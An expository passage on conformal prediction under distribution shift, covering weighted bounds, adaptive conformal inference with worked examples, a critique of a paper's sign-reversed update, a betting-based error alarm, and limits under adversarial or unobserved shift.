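Suppose a company has one calibration case from each of the past 500 days, and the distance grows by 0.001 with each day of age. The table compares equal weights with weights that shrink by a fixed factor each day. The third column uses the same rule of thumb as before.

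| Weight of a case k days old | Largest possible loss of coverage | Effective number of cases | Share of the infinite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 500 | 0.2% |
| 0.98ᵏ | 9.8 points | 99 | 2% |
| 0.95ᵏ | 3.8 points | 39 | 5% |
| 0.85ᵏ | 1.1 points | 12 | 15% |

With a 90% target, the bound guarantees only 40% coverage for equal weights and 86.2% for weights of 0.95ᵏ. Weights of 0.85ᵏ raise the guarantee further, but the infinite score then has more than 10% of the total weight, so every prediction interval is infinitely wide.

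The actual loss of coverage may be much smaller than the bound. It depends on how far the distribution of the scores has changed, so a change in inputs that the model ignores does no harm. Coverage can also rise if outcomes become easier to predict. On records of electricity use in Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below 90% for a long stretch, while that of the weighted version stayed close to 90%.

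The bound requires no assumption about the data, but it is only useful to someone who has reason to think that the weighted distances are small. Barber and colleagues suggest that a rough idea of how the data change, such as knowing that the drift is gradual, is enough to choose sensible weights, but the loss of coverage can't be calculated from it because the distances are unknown. One advantage of fixed weights over reweighting by input ratios is that they do not reduce coverage if the data turn out to be exchangeable.

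### Adjusting after each outcome

If the true outcomes arrive one by one, a system can correct itself. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the conformal method but change its α after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the value used for prediction t, errₜ is 1 if that prediction set missed the true outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers αₜ, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises αₜ slightly. With α = 10% and γ = 0.05, each miss subtracts 4.5 percentage points and each hit adds 0.5.

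| Prediction | αₜ | Result | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | miss | 5.5% |
| 2 | 5.5% | hit | 6.0% |
| 3 | 6.0% | miss | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1.5% | miss | −3.0% |
| 5 | −3.0% | hit | −2.5% |

When αₜ is negative, the prediction set contains every possible outcome, so the fifth prediction could not miss. When αₜ is above 1, the set is empty.

To find the long-run miss rate, we add up the updates for T predictions:

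αₜ₊₁ at t = T equals α₁ + γT(α − average of errₜ).

Rearranging gives

average miss rate − α = (α₁ − final value) / (γT).

The final value can't be far below zero. Once αₜ is negative, the next set can't miss, so αₜ has to rise, and a single step is always smaller than γ. By the same reasoning, it never goes above 1 + γ. The average miss rate therefore differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

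In their experiments, Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 and started at α₁ = 10%, which gives a bound of 181/T on how far the miss rate can fall below the 10% target. It can exceed the target by at most (0.10 + 0.005) / (0.005T), or 21/T, so it is at most 12.1% after 1,000 predictions and 10.2% after 10,000.

This derivation uses only arithmetic. It holds for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses after seeing the system's past predictions.

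#### Stock prices and an election

Gibbs and Candès first predicted stock volatility, measured as the square of each day's percentage price change. They refitted a standard financial model every day on about five years of data and measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days. With a fixed α, coverage moved far from 90%, and it collapsed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage varied no more than independent misses at a 10% rate would produce. They show results for four of the 12 stocks they tested, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all 12.

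Even with the adaptive method, coverage fluctuated much more widely when the score was each prediction's error in absolute terms instead of relative to the predicted volatility.

The other experiment predicted the number of votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 US counties in the 2020 presidential election, using a method similar to the one *The Washington Post* had used on election night. The researchers ordered the counties from east to west by time zone to imitate the order in which results come in. The fixed method's coverage dropped sharply whenever the time zone changed, while the adaptive method's stayed near 90%. The task was easier than predicting on a real election night, because the method received each county's result before predicting the next one, whereas a newsroom has to predict all the missing counties at once.

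#### What a long-run average allows

The bound doesn't apply to any particular prediction. Suppose the data suddenly change so much that every ordinary prediction set misses. With γ = 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.45 percentage points, so if αₜ starts at 10%, the system misses 23 times in a row before its sets contain every possible value.

After that, αₜ stays near zero. One miss lowers it by as much as nine hits raise it, so the system gives about nine sets that contain every possible outcome for each ordinary set that misses. The miss rate approaches 10%, as the bound requires, but none of the predictions is useful. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this kind of guarantee weaker than ordinary coverage but notes that methods that assume limited departures from exchangeability can't handle large, unknown shifts.

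A larger step size makes the sets adapt faster but fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès also prove that the miss rate stays near the target at a typical moment if conditions change slowly, but their proof assumes a simplified model of the data.

The method also needs the true outcome after each prediction. That is realistic for stock prices, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults.

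### An update with the wrong sign

Kotte also tried adaptive updating on the 16 transfers between datasets, and it failed on 14 of them, just as fixed thresholds had. This is not good evidence against the method, because the update in the paper seems to be reversed. The system accepts an answer if its confidence is at least λ, and the printed rule is

λₜ = λₜ₋₁ + γ(α − observed error),

where a withheld answer counts as an error of zero. A mistake therefore lowers the threshold, so the system accepts more answers when it should accept fewer. The pseudocode and the proof in the appendix have the same sign.

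The results are what such a rule would produce. Mistakes lower the threshold, which leads to more mistakes, while withheld answers raise it, which leads to more withholding. Half of the runs answered at least 90% of the questions, with about the same error rate as answering everything. Another five withheld at least 75%. Kotte reports better results when the data changed gradually, but those experiments presumably used the same update and are equally hard to interpret.

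Reversing the sign would not be enough to control the accepted-error rate. Since withheld answers count as zero, the 10% target would apply to mistakes as a share of all questions, including those the system didn't answer. If the system answered 40% of the questions, one in four of its answers could be wrong. Kotte acknowledges this difference.

### Raising an alarm

A system with a fixed threshold can at least detect when its error rate passes the limit. Each daily check of an ordinary confidence bound adds another chance of a false alarm. Kotte's appendix describes an alarm that avoids this problem. It resembles the betting bound for accepted answers, except that the gambler bets that the system is doing badly.

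Suppose the limit is 10%. With a stake of 1, each wrong answer multiplies the gambler's money by 1.9 and each right one by 0.9, and the alarm goes off if the money grows from 1 to 20. If every accepted answer has at most a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the system runs. The table gives the approximate number of accepted answers before the alarm at different error rates.

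| True error rate | Answers before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 15% | 450 |
| 20% | 70 |
| 30% | 25 |
| 50% | 11 |

A large increase in errors sets off the alarm quickly, but at an error rate of 15% the system would typically make almost 70 mistakes first. With a smaller stake, the alarm would detect an increase to 15% sooner but a large increase later. The alarm needs outcomes only for accepted answers. If people check only a random sample of these, the numbers in the table refer to checked answers. The alarm doesn't require independent or exchangeable data. It can go off after a bad week even if the error rate over the whole year is below 10%, which most users would probably want.

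### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Spammers, fraudsters and people trying to misuse a chatbot choose their inputs to defeat the system. If they send only a small share of the inputs, average coverage falls only slightly. Suppose they send 5% of new cases, and the prediction set misses the true answer in all of them. If the remaining cases still resemble the calibration set, overall coverage is at least 0.95 × 90%, or 85.5%. But coverage is zero on the attackers' cases, which may be the ones that matter.

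Adaptive conformal inference keeps its long-run average coverage even if an adversary controls all the inputs, because it can always make up for past misses with sets that contain every possible answer. A system that gives single answers can't do this, since withholding an answer doesn't reduce the error rate among the answers it has already given.

Kotte proposes a monitor for such systems. It records the outcomes of all questions, including those it declines to answer, and answers only at thresholds where an upper bound on the past error rate is below the limit. On the 16 transfers, it never exceeded the 10% target, but only because it answered almost nothing. It was more useful on easier data, answering 65% of the cases without a mistake on JSON extraction with Qwen2.5 14B.

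The theorem covers only the average risk of past cases above a threshold, although Kotte describes the result as controlling the accepted-error rate under arbitrary shift. An adversary could send easy questions until the monitor started to answer, then send questions the model gets wrong.

The paper also includes an impossibility proof, but applies it only to systems that get feedback on the answers they release and not on those they withhold. In the proof, an adversary makes the first released answer wrong, so the accepted-error rate is 100%. The same adversary would defeat a system that also got feedback on withheld answers, because no system can get feedback on an answer before giving it. Extra feedback therefore can't provide a guarantee that holds at every moment, but it does help a system detect a change and stop.

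### When outcomes never arrive

Adaptive updating and the alarm both need new outcomes. Without them, a classifier can still be trained to tell old inputs from new ones. If it succeeds, the inputs have changed, and the weighted methods may help. Even if it fails, the relation between inputs and outcomes may have changed. Suppose a recession doubles the default rate among applicants whose incomes and credit histories look the same as before. A bank that sees only the applications has the same data as it would have had without the recession, so no method can detect the change.

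The remaining option is to assume a limit on the size of the change and leave a margin for it. Gibbs and Candès describe a method of this kind by Maxime Cauchois and colleagues, which uses a fixed, smaller α. If the total variation distance between old and new data is at most 0.05, no event's probability can have changed by more than 5 percentage points, so sets built for 95% coverage still have at least 90%. The margin makes the sets larger, even if the data haven't changed.

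Showing that the assumed limit is high enough requires some outcomes, because inputs alone can only show when it is too low. A few dozen outcomes may be enough to reveal a large change, as they were for the outside laboratories in the biopsy study.
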